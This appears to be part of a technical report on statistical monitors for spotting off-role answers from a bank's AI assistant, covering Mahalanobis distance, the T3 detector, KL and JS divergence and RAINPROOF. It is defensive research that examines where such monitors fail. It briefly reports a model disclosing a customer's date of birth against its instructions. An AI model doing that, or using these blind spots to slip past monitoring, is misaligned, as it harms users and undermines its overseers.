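Cosine and nearest-neighbour scores treat every direction in the embedding space alike, but in-role answers vary more in some directions than in others. The bank's approved answers, for example, may vary widely in which product they discuss but hardly at all in whether they tell the customer what to buy. Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures how far a response lies from the reference set's average, scaled by the set's spread in each direction. A small difference in a direction where in-role answers hardly vary can then count for more than a large one where they vary a lot. The distance may therefore catch the fund recommendation, provided the embedding has a direction that reflects recommending and the bank can estimate the spread along it.

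### Distance in units of spread

For a single number, the calculation is familiar: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. For a vector x, the distance is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the variance.

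Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are

D(2, 0) = √(2²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1

D(0, 2) = √(0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = 4

The first point is one standard deviation out and the second is four.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between coordinates. If the mean is at the origin, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.05 and the point (1, −1) has a distance of 3.16. None of these coordinate values is unusual by itself, but a high first coordinate rarely occurs with a low second coordinate in the reference set.

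Some papers and software leave out the square root. *Statistical analysis of periodic data in neuroscience* (2021) warns that the standard functions in R and Matlab return D². Responses rank the same either way, but a threshold of 3 on D corresponds to 9 on D².

### Fitting the distribution

The operator first turns each reference text into a vector, using either an ordinary embedder or hidden activations, the numbers a language model computes internally for each token. The usual method averages the activations over all the tokens of the response. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this and treats the resulting distance as a sign of how familiar a response is, not how confident the model was. Activations require access to the model's internals, which an operator renting a closed model doesn't have.

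Scaling the vectors to length 1 before fitting helps. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that varying vector lengths break the method's assumptions and make it worse at detecting unfamiliar images, much as Sun and colleagues found for nearest neighbours.

The covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than the mean. In 1,024 dimensions, it has 524,800 distinct entries, and the bank has only two thousand approved answers to estimate them from. If there are no more answers than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used without modification. Even with somewhat more answers, the estimates are poor, and the smallest variances come out too small. Because the formula divides by the variances, errors in the smallest ones affect the score most.

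There are three common remedies.

- Ignore the correlations and keep only the variance of each coordinate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the change in activations from one layer of a model to the next.
- Shrink the matrix, which means mixing it with a simpler one. A common choice is (1 − λ)Σ + λvI, where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses λ from the data.
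- Reduce the number of dimensions first, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for attacks on language models, applies PCA to hidden activations and then shrinks the covariance as well.

Each remedy reduces the sensitivity that makes the distance useful. In the two-dimensional example, shrinking with λ = 0.2 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.625 and 0.625. The distance of (0, 2) drops from 4 to 2.53, while that of (2, 0) barely changes. PCA can do more harm. If it keeps only the first direction, (0, 2) is projected onto the mean and its distance becomes 0.

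This loss matters if off-role responses differ from in-role ones mainly in the low-variance directions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the most informative anomalies in its activations appear there, though it targets problems such as hidden backdoors rather than departures from a role. The bank could test several numbers of dimensions on labelled responses to see which works best.

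### Why the fitted texts score too low

Reference texts score too low here too, because the matrix is fitted to those same texts. Pires and Branco (2019) quantify this effect in *High dimensionality*. For n texts in d dimensions, with n greater than d, the average squared distance of the fitted texts is always d(n − 1)/n, so a reference set full of off-role responses gives the same average as a clean one.

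If the distribution is fitted to n texts in d dimensions, with n no larger than d + 1, and the distance uses only the directions in which the texts vary, every fitted text has the same distance from the mean, (n − 1)/√n. No fitted text can exceed this distance, even with fewer dimensions. For ten texts the limit is 2.85, so a rule that removes fitted texts more than three standard deviations from the mean would never remove any, however unusual.

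New texts are under no such constraint. If the vectors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected squared distance of a new in-role text is

d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1) / (n − d − 2)

For the bank's two thousand answers in 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance averages about 2,100 for new in-role answers and about 1,024 for the fitted answers. A threshold that passed 95% of the fitted answers would therefore flag almost every new in-role answer. If the bank first reduces the vectors to 50 dimensions, the averages are about 51 and 50, and the problem nearly disappears.

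Pires and Branco also show how easily outlier detectors flag ordinary samples. They simulated groups of 40 normally distributed samples with 2,000 variables each, based on a cancer dataset, and ran five detectors designed to flag 2.5% of ordinary samples, or one in 40. The median number flagged ranged from 2 to 17. With only five variables, most of the detectors flagged closer to the intended number.

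Setting aside several hundred approved answers for scoring solves the problem. If the bank can't spare them, it can leave out one answer at a time, refit on the rest, and score the one it left out. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* calibrates its threshold this way.

### Why three standard deviations is no guide

The distance is measured in standard deviations, so three is a reasonable cut-off when there are few dimensions. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) uses it in an example of this kind. The cut-off stops working as the number of dimensions grows, even if the operator knows the covariance perfectly.

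The squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. For normally distributed data, each term averages 1, so the sum averages d, the number of dimensions, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The share of ordinary points more than three units from the mean rises from 0.3% in one dimension to 1.1% in two, 53% in ten and practically 100% in 1,024. In 1,024 dimensions, a typical distance is √1,024 = 32, and 90% of points lie between about 30.8 and 33.2 units from the mean.

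Real text behaves similarly. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured the distances of 10,000 harmless instructions from their mean in a 1,024-dimensional embedding. The distances closely followed the theoretical pattern, with most of the texts in a thin shell around an almost empty centre. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 on a language model's final-layer activations. An operator therefore has to set the threshold from held-out scores, for example at a chosen quantile.

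Having many dimensions also adds noise, which a suitable threshold doesn't remove. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) proves that, in a standard model of outliers, the expected gap between the squared distances of outliers and ordinary points doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. However, the random variation in those distances grows as the number of dimensions increases.

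If off-role responses are shifted by five standard deviations in one direction but otherwise distributed like ordinary responses, their squared Mahalanobis distance is higher by 25 on average. In two dimensions, where ordinary responses average 2, the AUROC is 0.999. In 1,024 dimensions, where ordinary responses average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, the AUROC is only 0.65, because the score also sums variation from 1,023 directions unrelated to the shift.

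### Relative Mahalanobis distance

One remedy is to fit a second, broader distribution and subtract the distance from it. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced this for classifiers, and the result is called relative Mahalanobis distance:

relative score = D²(x; in-role fit) − D²(x; background fit)

Directions in which in-role and general text vary in the same way add about the same amount to both terms and cancel, so the score depends on the directions in which the two differ. A negative score means the text fits the in-role distribution better than the background distribution, and a positive score means the opposite.

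The bank could reasonably use as its background the same model's answers to general questions, generated without the bank's system prompt. The squared distances below are invented to show how using this background could change the order of the three test cases.

| Response | In-role fit | Background fit | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee answer | 1,010 | 1,090 | −80 |
| Fund recommendation | 1,060 | 1,020 | +40 |
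| Poem refusal | 1,150 | 1,170 | −20 |

The plain distance ranks the poem refusal as furthest from the role, but the relative score ranks the fund recommendation as furthest. This is because general assistants often give such advice, while the refusal is unusual for both the role and general assistants. We don't know whether real embeddings would behave this well.

The method's main test on generated text, by Ren, Luo and colleagues in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), is now four years old. It used two fairly small models, one that summarised news articles and one that translated English into French. The researchers averaged the final layer's activations over each text and fitted separate distributions to the inputs and the outputs. If a customer asked a bank's assistant for a poem and it refused, the distance from the input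 distribution would depend on the request, and the distance from the output distribution would depend on the refusal. A detector of off-role responses therefore needs the output distribution.

The summarising model was trained on BBC articles paired with one-sentence summaries. Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain distribution to 10,000 of these pairs and the background to 10,000 web pages. For the output background, they used the model's own summaries of those pages, so they needed no human-written ones. They tested how well each score separated BBC material from two other news collections (a near shift) and from three collections of forum posts and chats (a far shift).

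They compared the distances with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens it produced. The table gives the AUROC for scores computed on the outputs.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | ForumSum (far) | SAMSum (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
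| Nearest neighbour (k = 1,000) | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, in-domain against background | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, so the model's summaries of unfamiliar articles had lower perplexity on average than its summaries of familiar ones. For several CNN articles, the whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign low perplexity to a stock sentence that has nothing to do with the article. An operator who uses perplexity to find off-role responses has the same problem, because a general model produces text like the fund recommendation fluently.

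Subtracting the background helped most where plain Mahalanobis distance was weak. On the inputs, it raised the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. The nearest-neighbour figures may understate how well that method can perform, because Ren and colleagues took k = 1,000 from work on images and did not tune it, although it is a tenth of their reference set.

A simple classifier trained to distinguish in-domain text from background text did even better on near shifts. An operator who has collected a background set could train one instead, but it gave near and far shifts similar scores, so it is less useful for measuring how far a text is from the domain.

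On the BBC summaries, perplexity agreed with human quality ratings better than the distances did, with a rank correlation of 0.26 against 0.05 for the relative output distance. On the SAMSum chats, the distance did better, with 0.31 against 0.07 for perplexity. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores gave a correlation of 0.42 over all the collections together, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone.

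In the translation tests, the relative input distance reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the nine collections, while perplexity never exceeded 0.66. Every method performed poorly on the ninth, a collection of legal text, with AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.51. The legal text's vocabulary overlapped with the training data more than that of held-out training text did (48.8% of distinct words against 45.4%), and the model translated it better than any other collection. It is therefore debatable whether a detector should have flagged this text, even though it came from a new source.

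The bank can't rely on the same reassurance, because the fund recommendation uses equally familiar wording and missing it would be serious. The collections that the distances did separate differed in publisher, format or subject, and a conduct breach doesn't have to differ in any of these.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues apply the same general idea to safety filtering by describing what harmless text looks like and flagging whatever differs from it. They first compare two simple scores on 10,000 harmless and 2,000 toxic texts. Euclidean distance from the harmless mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

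The apparent advantage of using the covariance didn't hold up in their later tests. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on six toxicity benchmarks, and below chance on five of six sets of attacks and harmful requests. Some of the early advantage may come from scoring the texts used for the fit. If the covariance was estimated from the same 10,000 harmless texts, the fit alone could produce a large gap. With normally distributed vectors in 1,024 dimensions, even new harmless texts would score above the fitted ones with an AUROC of about 0.96.

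Their own detector, T3, uses nearest neighbours instead. It embeds each text with three embedders and uses two kinds of ball to compute four numbers from each embedding.

- Around every reference text, it draws a ball that reaches to that text's k-th nearest reference neighbour. The first number records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and the second reflects how many it falls inside.
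- Around the new text, it draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts *being tested*. The third number is the share of reference texts inside this ball, and the fourth records whether there are any.

The paper calls two of these numbers precision and recall, but they are not the error measures of the same names. To avoid the bias from scoring the same texts used for fitting, T3 computes the numbers for harmless texts by comparing one half of the reference set with the other. It fits a model to the twelve numbers, either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around a single kind of data. T3 then flags texts whose numbers are unusual for harmless text.

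The results on toxicity are very good. The SVM version has an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99 on the six benchmarks, and its false positive rate at 95% recall runs from 2.0% to 18.6%. The 2.0% is from a benchmark of offensive tweets, on which a safety model called DuoGuard had a rate of 75.2%. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, but their table lists a lower rate of 51.7% for Google's Perspective API on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, Perspective slightly outperformed T3.

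The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of harmless texts a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the harmful examples. T3 needs no harmful examples for fitting, but finding this threshold requires them. A bank with only approved answers could fit T3 but couldn't find the threshold for 95% recall or measure the false positive rate there.

The other results are mixed:

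| Test | AUROC (SVM version) |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, six benchmarks | 0.96–0.99 |
| Harmful prompts in five domains, such as code and human resources | 0.96–1.00 |
| Toxic prompts in 14 languages | 0.98 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one over-refusal benchmark | 0.93 |
| Attacks and harmful requests, six benchmarks | 0.58–0.96 |

The domain and language tests took their harmless examples from a general collection rather than from the same domain or language, so a detector could do well by flagging anything about human resources or anything in Japanese. The over-refusal benchmark is fairer because its harmless prompts come from the same source as the toxic ones, and models tend to refuse them by mistake. On that benchmark, the false positive rate at 95% recall was 25%.

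T3's strongest numbers, the two that use balls around the new text, also depend on what else is in the test batch. In an ablation (a test that removes parts of a method), these two alone gave a false positive rate below 4% at 95% recall, compared with 21% to 35% for the two that use balls around reference texts. If most of the batch is harmful, a harmful text has close neighbours in it, so its ball stays small and contains no reference texts. Off-role responses are rare in the bank's traffic, so the ball around one would have to grow until it reached in-role responses, and probably reference texts too. The off-role response would then look more ordinary than the harmful texts did on the benchmark.

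The false positive rate also depends on the embedder. On the offensive tweets, it rose from 2% to about 40% with larger embedders of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ganguly and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of embedder, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Two tests near the end of the paper are the most informative for a role detector. Nearly every method, including the simple ones, did extremely well when the in-distribution texts were mathematics problems and the outliers were about subjects such as cooking or philosophy. But no method did significantly better than chance at separating preferred from rejected responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity in the supposedly safe half of the collection. However, the two responses in each pair also answer the same prompt, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity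 above 0.95. Two responses from the bank's assistant, one recommending a fund and one declining to, would make a similar pair. These detectors should therefore catch the fractions homework, but the bank shouldn't rely on them to catch investment advice.

### Roles with several topics

Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set by one centre and one covariance matrix, which suits a single bell-shaped cloud. When a role covers several topics, it has the same weakness as the average rule for cosines. *MMDCP* (2025) points out that a single fit then measures distance from the centre of the whole mixture rather than from the centre of any class.

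Suppose there are two equally common topics, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. A single distribution fitted to both has its centre at (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 10 and a vertical variance of 1. A typical answer at (3, 0) gets a distance of 3/√10, or 0.95, while a fund recommendation at (0, 0), where the bank has no answers, gets a distance of 0. Dividing by the spread makes this worse because the gap between the topics inflates the variance in the direction that would reveal the recommendation.

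One alternative is to fit each topic separately and use the smallest distance, which gives the recommendation a score of 3 and the typical answer a score of 0. However, 2,000 answers spread over 40 topics leave only 50 for each, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance* avoids this problem by giving each class its own mean but using one covariance matrix for all classes, computed from every text's deviation from its class mean. This assumes that all the topics have clouds of embeddings with about the same shape. It also requires topic labels, which the bank may already have if it sorts its enquiries.

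*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this design in a filter for language-model software. The filter has two classes, safe and unsafe, and flags an input as unfamiliar if it is far from both. The bank shouldn't give a known kind of off-role response its own class, because responses of that kind would then score as close to the role.

An operator without topic labels can fit a mixture of normal distributions, which infers the groups from the data. But in Ganguly and colleagues' tests, a mixture of eight groups with a shared covariance matrix scored within 0.004 of plain Mahalanobis distance on all six toxicity benchmarks. Either fitting a single normal distribution wasn't the main problem on that data, or eight groups were too few to fix it.

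Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on those benchmarks, well above plain Mahalanobis distance, but Mahalanobis distance did better on Ren and colleagues' summaries. The reference texts may explain the difference, since one-sentence BBC summaries are much more alike than a mixture of general instructions. Ganguly and colleagues tried combining the approaches by fitting a small covariance matrix around each text's neighbours, but the estimated shapes became so elongated that the results approached chance.

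For a role with a few well-populated topics, one mean per topic with a shared, shrunken covariance matrix seems the most promising version of Mahalanobis distance. For a role with many small topics, the nearest-neighbour rule is simpler and requires less estimation. The bank probably falls between these cases and should try both methods on the same held-out answers.

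## KL divergence between token distributions

The scores described so far compare texts or the activations behind them. Divergence scores instead use the next-token distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary (usually tens of thousands or more). These probabilities add up to 1. The distribution contains information that the finished text lacks. For example, if the bank's assistant declines to recommend a fund but had a 40% chance of recommending one, a reviewer could see how close it came to a breach from the distribution, but not from the text.

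Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two distributions differ. Researchers use it for several different kinds of comparison, and a large value can be a good or bad sign depending on the comparison.

### Calculating the divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same vocabulary, the KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit.

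Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The deployed model gives them the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a reference gives them q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085 nats

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.092 nats

A token's log ratio, log(p/q), is positive if p gives the token a higher probability than q does. KL(p ‖ q) is the average log ratio of tokens drawn from p. An operator who knows only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote can therefore estimate the divergence by averaging their log ratios over the response. This estimate is noisy and can even be negative.

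The divergences in the two directions are nearly equal here, but they can differ greatly when one distribution gives almost no probability to something that is fairly likely under the other. Suppose the assistant can either decline to recommend a fund or recommend one. The deployed model gives these options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reference gives them 0.999999 and 0.000001. The divergence of the deployed model from the reference is 3.5 nats, while the reverse is 0.36. The first direction suits a detector better because it is large when the deployed model is likely to do something that the reference would almost never do. However, it becomes infinite if the reference probability is exactly 0.

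Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 nats (about 0.69), or 1 bit. It is 0.022 nats in the three-token example and 0.117 nats in the fund example.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked models to recommend films after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, and after matching neutral conversations. The first token of a film's title could be quite likely after one conversation and have almost no probability after the other. This can make KL divergence arbitrarily large, so they chose JS divergence instead.

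Because JS divergence has an upper limit, it hardly distinguishes between an output the reference produces once in a thousand times and one it produces once in a million. If the reference gave the fund recommendation a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.000001, KL divergence would fall from 3.5 to 1.5, but JS divergence would only fall from 0.117 to 0.114.

### Four comparisons that share the name

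An operator could apply these formulas in at least four ways.

| Comparison | What it requires | Sign of an off-role response |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model and a reference model | Probabilities from both models | Large divergence |
| Same model with and without its role prompt | Probabilities from two runs of one model | Small divergence, where the prompt should matter |
| Response's averaged distribution and stored in-role ones | Probabilities for every response | Large divergence from the nearest stored one |
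| Word counts in two sets of responses | Text only | Large divergence |

In the first comparison, the reference model represents correct behaviour, so it also needs the system prompt that sets the role. If the bank gave it only the conversation, it would assign high probability to a birthday poem, and the refusal to write one would get a high divergence score. With the system prompt, the reference model would probably refuse too, and the score would be low. An advantage over embedding distance is that the bank doesn't need a stored refusal.

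The second comparison can reverse the flagging decision. Suppose a customer asks what to do with their savings, and the assistant can again either decline or make a recommendation. The probabilities below are invented.

| State of the prompt | With prompt (decline, recommend) | Without prompt (decline, recommend) | KL divergence | Log ratio of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 | −2.20 |
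| Ignored | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the prompt has no effect on the model, perhaps late in a long conversation, the model recommends a fund nine times in ten and the divergence is 0. A detector that flags large divergences would miss this, so the bank would have to flag small ones instead.

A divergence near 0 isn't enough to flag a response, because it also occurs wherever the prompt makes no difference. A general assistant closes a conversation with much the same words as the bank's assistant, and those words aren't off-role. A low divergence is informative only on questions where the prompt ought to change the answer, so the bank might measure it on a fixed set of these, such as questions about savings or poems.

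The divergence also doesn't depend on which reply the model picks. When the prompt is effective, the divergence is 1.76 whether the assistant declines or recommends. The log ratio is +2.20 for declining and −2.20 for recommending, because the prompt made the recommendation nine times less likely. The log ratio therefore seems better for judging a single response, though it too is 0 when the model ignores the prompt.

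Another difficulty is that any change to a prompt moves the probabilities somewhat. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, controlled for this. They presented the same text to 25 open-weight models as a message from the model itself, the user or the system, and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions along the text. For comparison, they kept the text as a user message and changed one ordinary word in the sentence before it.

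In the models that could distinguish their own messages from the user's, changing the word shifted the predictions by a median of 8% as much as changing the speaker did. In models whose activations showed no special treatment of their own messages, the figure was 81%, so changing the speaker had only slightly more effect than changing the word. The bank could use the same control by replacing "customers" with "clients" in its system prompt and measuring the divergence. If removing the whole prompt produces about the same divergence, the prompt probably has little effect at that point in the conversation.

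The token distribution can shift clearly without changing what the model does. Li and colleagues asked six of the models for the last number in the message, or for the product of two unrelated numbers. All six answered at least 93% of these questions correctly regardless of who the message came from, even though the source had changed their next-token predictions.

The third comparison averages a response's next-token distributions and finds the nearest average among stored in-role responses. RAINPROOF, described below, is based on this comparison.

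The fourth comparison uses counts of the tokens the model wrote instead of its probabilities. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, used it while training eight Qwen models further on German medical text. At 18 points in the training, they pooled the tokens from each model's answers to 216 prompts and computed the JS divergence from the original model's answers. For the five models whose curves levelled off clearly enough to fit, 90% of the shift had occurred after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. An LLM judge's preference for the new answers levelled off at about the same point, 1.7 billion, but accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. The divergence followed how medical the answers sounded more closely than what the models knew, so Doll and colleagues treat it as a measure of surface vocabulary, not of quality.

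Comparing word counts requires enough text. Suppose the reference set uses 1,000 words equally often, and a new response consists of 50 different words, all from that set. The JS divergence between them is about 0.85 bits out of a possible 1, because the response lacks 950 of the reference words. A bank could use word counts to compare one week's responses with another's, but it would learn little about a single response. It would also miss a fund recommendation that used the same words as legitimate answers.

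### Measuring drift against GPT-4.1

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used the first comparison to study conversations of several turns. They define context drift as a gradual divergence of a model's outputs from behaviour consistent with its goal. At turn t they measure

D(t) = KL(q(t) ‖ p(t))

where q(t) is the tested model's distribution and p(t) is the reference's. The reference was GPT-4.1, given the original goal and the same conversation so far. The tested models were LLaMA 3.1 in its 8B and 70B versions and Qwen 2 7B.

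In the first of two tasks, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user kept making conflicting requests, such as for a personal anecdote. The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with shop and airline assistants. The tested model played the customer, with a profile and a goal. In one example, the model disclosed the customer's date of birth even though the profile included an instruction not to. This is a conduct failure much like those the bank worries about, though the model was playing the customer rather than the assistant.

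Dongre and colleagues report that the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of continuing to grow, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. However, the paper's tables give different values for the level. Each cell below gives the KL divergence without reminders and then with them.

| Model | Summary of reminder effects | Average over τ-bench turns | Estimated stable level |
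|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.42 → 0.29 | 5.83 → 5.39 | 20.4 → 17.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.25 → 0.21 | 6.88 → 6.07 | 14.8 → 15.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.53 → 0.31 | 6.82 → 6.38 | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 | Not given | Not given | 1.8 → 0.6 |

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the divergence without reminders is about 0.4, 5.8 or 20, depending on the column. The task may explain the difference between the last two, since the estimated levels resemble those plotted for the rewriting task. The paper doesn't explain the values below 1, and the column containing them also lists a different Qwen model, Qwen 2.5 VL. The 8B model is closer to GPT-4.1 than the 70B model is in the τ-bench averages, but further away in the other two columns.

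The paper also gives three different values for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself: below 0.05 in the text, about 0.7 in a figure caption, and 1.8 in the table. A model compared with itself on identical input should have a divergence of practically 0, so some of the measured divergence must come from the procedure.

Vocabulary handling may be part of the reason. LLaMA, Qwen and GPT-4.1 divide text into different tokens, and the formula needs a probability from both models for each token. The paper reports a comparison of full distributions but doesn't explain how the vocabularies were matched, or how a full distribution was obtained from GPT-4.1. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Anyone working from such a list has to assign some small probability to the missing tokens, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. If the tested model gives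 a probability of 0.25 to a token missing from the list, that token adds 5.4 nats when the substitute probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.5 nats when it is 10⁻⁵.

The evidence for a force that pulls the divergence back to a stable level is weak. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b D(t)

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force and −a/b as the stable level. But b would be about −1 even if the divergence at each turn were only random noise around a constant, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Four of their six fitted values of b lie between −0.96 and −1.25, and the others are −1.43 and −2.44. The results are still consistent with a flat average, but they cover only eight turns. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, the decline became significant only in the last of more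 than 100 rounds.

The choice of reference could also hide drift. GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation as the tested model, including everything that might pull a model away from its goal. If both drifted in the same direction, the divergence between them wouldn't grow.

The results for reminders are more convincing. On τ-bench, Dongre and colleagues repeated the goal at turns 4 and 7, which reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The average rating from an LLM judge rose by 16% to 27%, roughly half to three quarters of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. But the judge's prompt included GPT-4.1's response as the ideal answer, so the two measures share a reference and aren't fully independent. A third measure, the semantic similarity between the responses, fell slightly for two of the three models.

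The difference between 6–12% and 16–27% doesn't mean much by itself. Two models from different companies phrase things differently, which produces a large divergence even when both follow the goal perfectly. A reminder can't remove that part of the divergence. An operator who uses a reference model should therefore first measure the divergence on approved in-role responses, then look for changes from that baseline. Dongre and colleagues did not test whether the divergence could identify individual off-role responses, so their paper provides no AUROC for this use.

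### RAINPROOF

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested divergence as a way to detect inputs unlike the training data, using only the model's output probabilities. The tests used the small translation and dialogue models of that time.

In the first, the detector has no reference set. It compares the distribution at each of the T positions in the response with the uniform distribution u, which gives every token the same probability, and takes the average:

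score = (1/T) Σ D(pₜ ‖ u)

When D is KL divergence, each term equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of pₜ, so it measures how concentrated that distribution is. In the three-token example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.30 and the flatter (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores 0.07. A high score means the model is confident, although the paper describes the score as uncertainty. High confidence can still be a warning sign, because models can be confident in the wrong thing. When the researchers gave a Spanish-to-English translator a sentence in Catalan, it copied the sentence out, probably with high confidence at every position.

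In the second scenario, the detector has a set R of stored distributions from ordinary inputs. It averages the next-token distributions over the response to get p̄ and finds the closest stored average:

score = minimum of D(r ‖ p̄) over all r in R

This is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, applied to probabilities instead of embeddings. It is just as sensitive to a bad stored example, but it shows a reviewer which example the detector matched. For the Catalan "Austràlia no és Àustria" (Australia is not Austria), the match was the Spanish "La vida no es fácil" (life is not easy), which has the same structure but a different meaning.

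For D, Darrin and colleagues mainly used Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL divergence as a limiting case:

D(p ‖ q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ p(t)^α q(t)^(1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes KL divergence. Smaller values of α give more weight to unlikely tokens, and the second score worked best with α close to 0. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones.

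| Score | New language | New subject area | New kind of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| RAINPROOF, no reference set | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF, with reference set | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The dialogue test is closest to the bank's situation. It used DialoGPT, an early chatbot model, adapted to conversations with a booking service. The unfamiliar inputs came from meetings, scripted scenes and everyday chat. The reference set helped, but the gain over Mahalanobis distance was small. The versions with and without the reference set both did worse on BLOOMZ, a more general model that follows instructions. With German as the unfamiliar language, the AUROC was 0.58 without the reference set and 0.71 with it.

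These detectors often discard inputs the model handles well. Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to let at least 80% of ordinary inputs through, then scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. For texts from new subject areas, the average score was 43.3 without a detector and 33.4 with one based on the probability of the most likely token, so the translations this detector removed were on average better than those it kept.

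Darrin and colleagues present RAINPROOF as better in this respect, and without a reference set it raised the average to 46.2. With a reference set, it lowered the average to 37.4 after removing 63% of these texts. The version with a reference set also had the best AUROC for new subject areas, so a detector can rank unfamiliar texts well and still be poor at removing badly handled ones. In the bank example, the poem refusal corresponds to a well-translated text on a new subject.

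Output likelihood was also unreliable. Translations with higher likelihood tended to be better for ordinary inputs but worse for unfamiliar ones, which agrees with the poor results Ren and colleagues got from perplexity.

### How an average hides the decisive token

All these scores except the word counts average over the positions in a response, but a breach may depend on only a few positions. Suppose a 100-token response has a divergence of 3.5 nats where the assistant begins to recommend a fund and 0.02 everywhere else. Its average is 0.055. A harmless response with slightly unusual phrasing and a divergence of 0.06 at every position would score higher.

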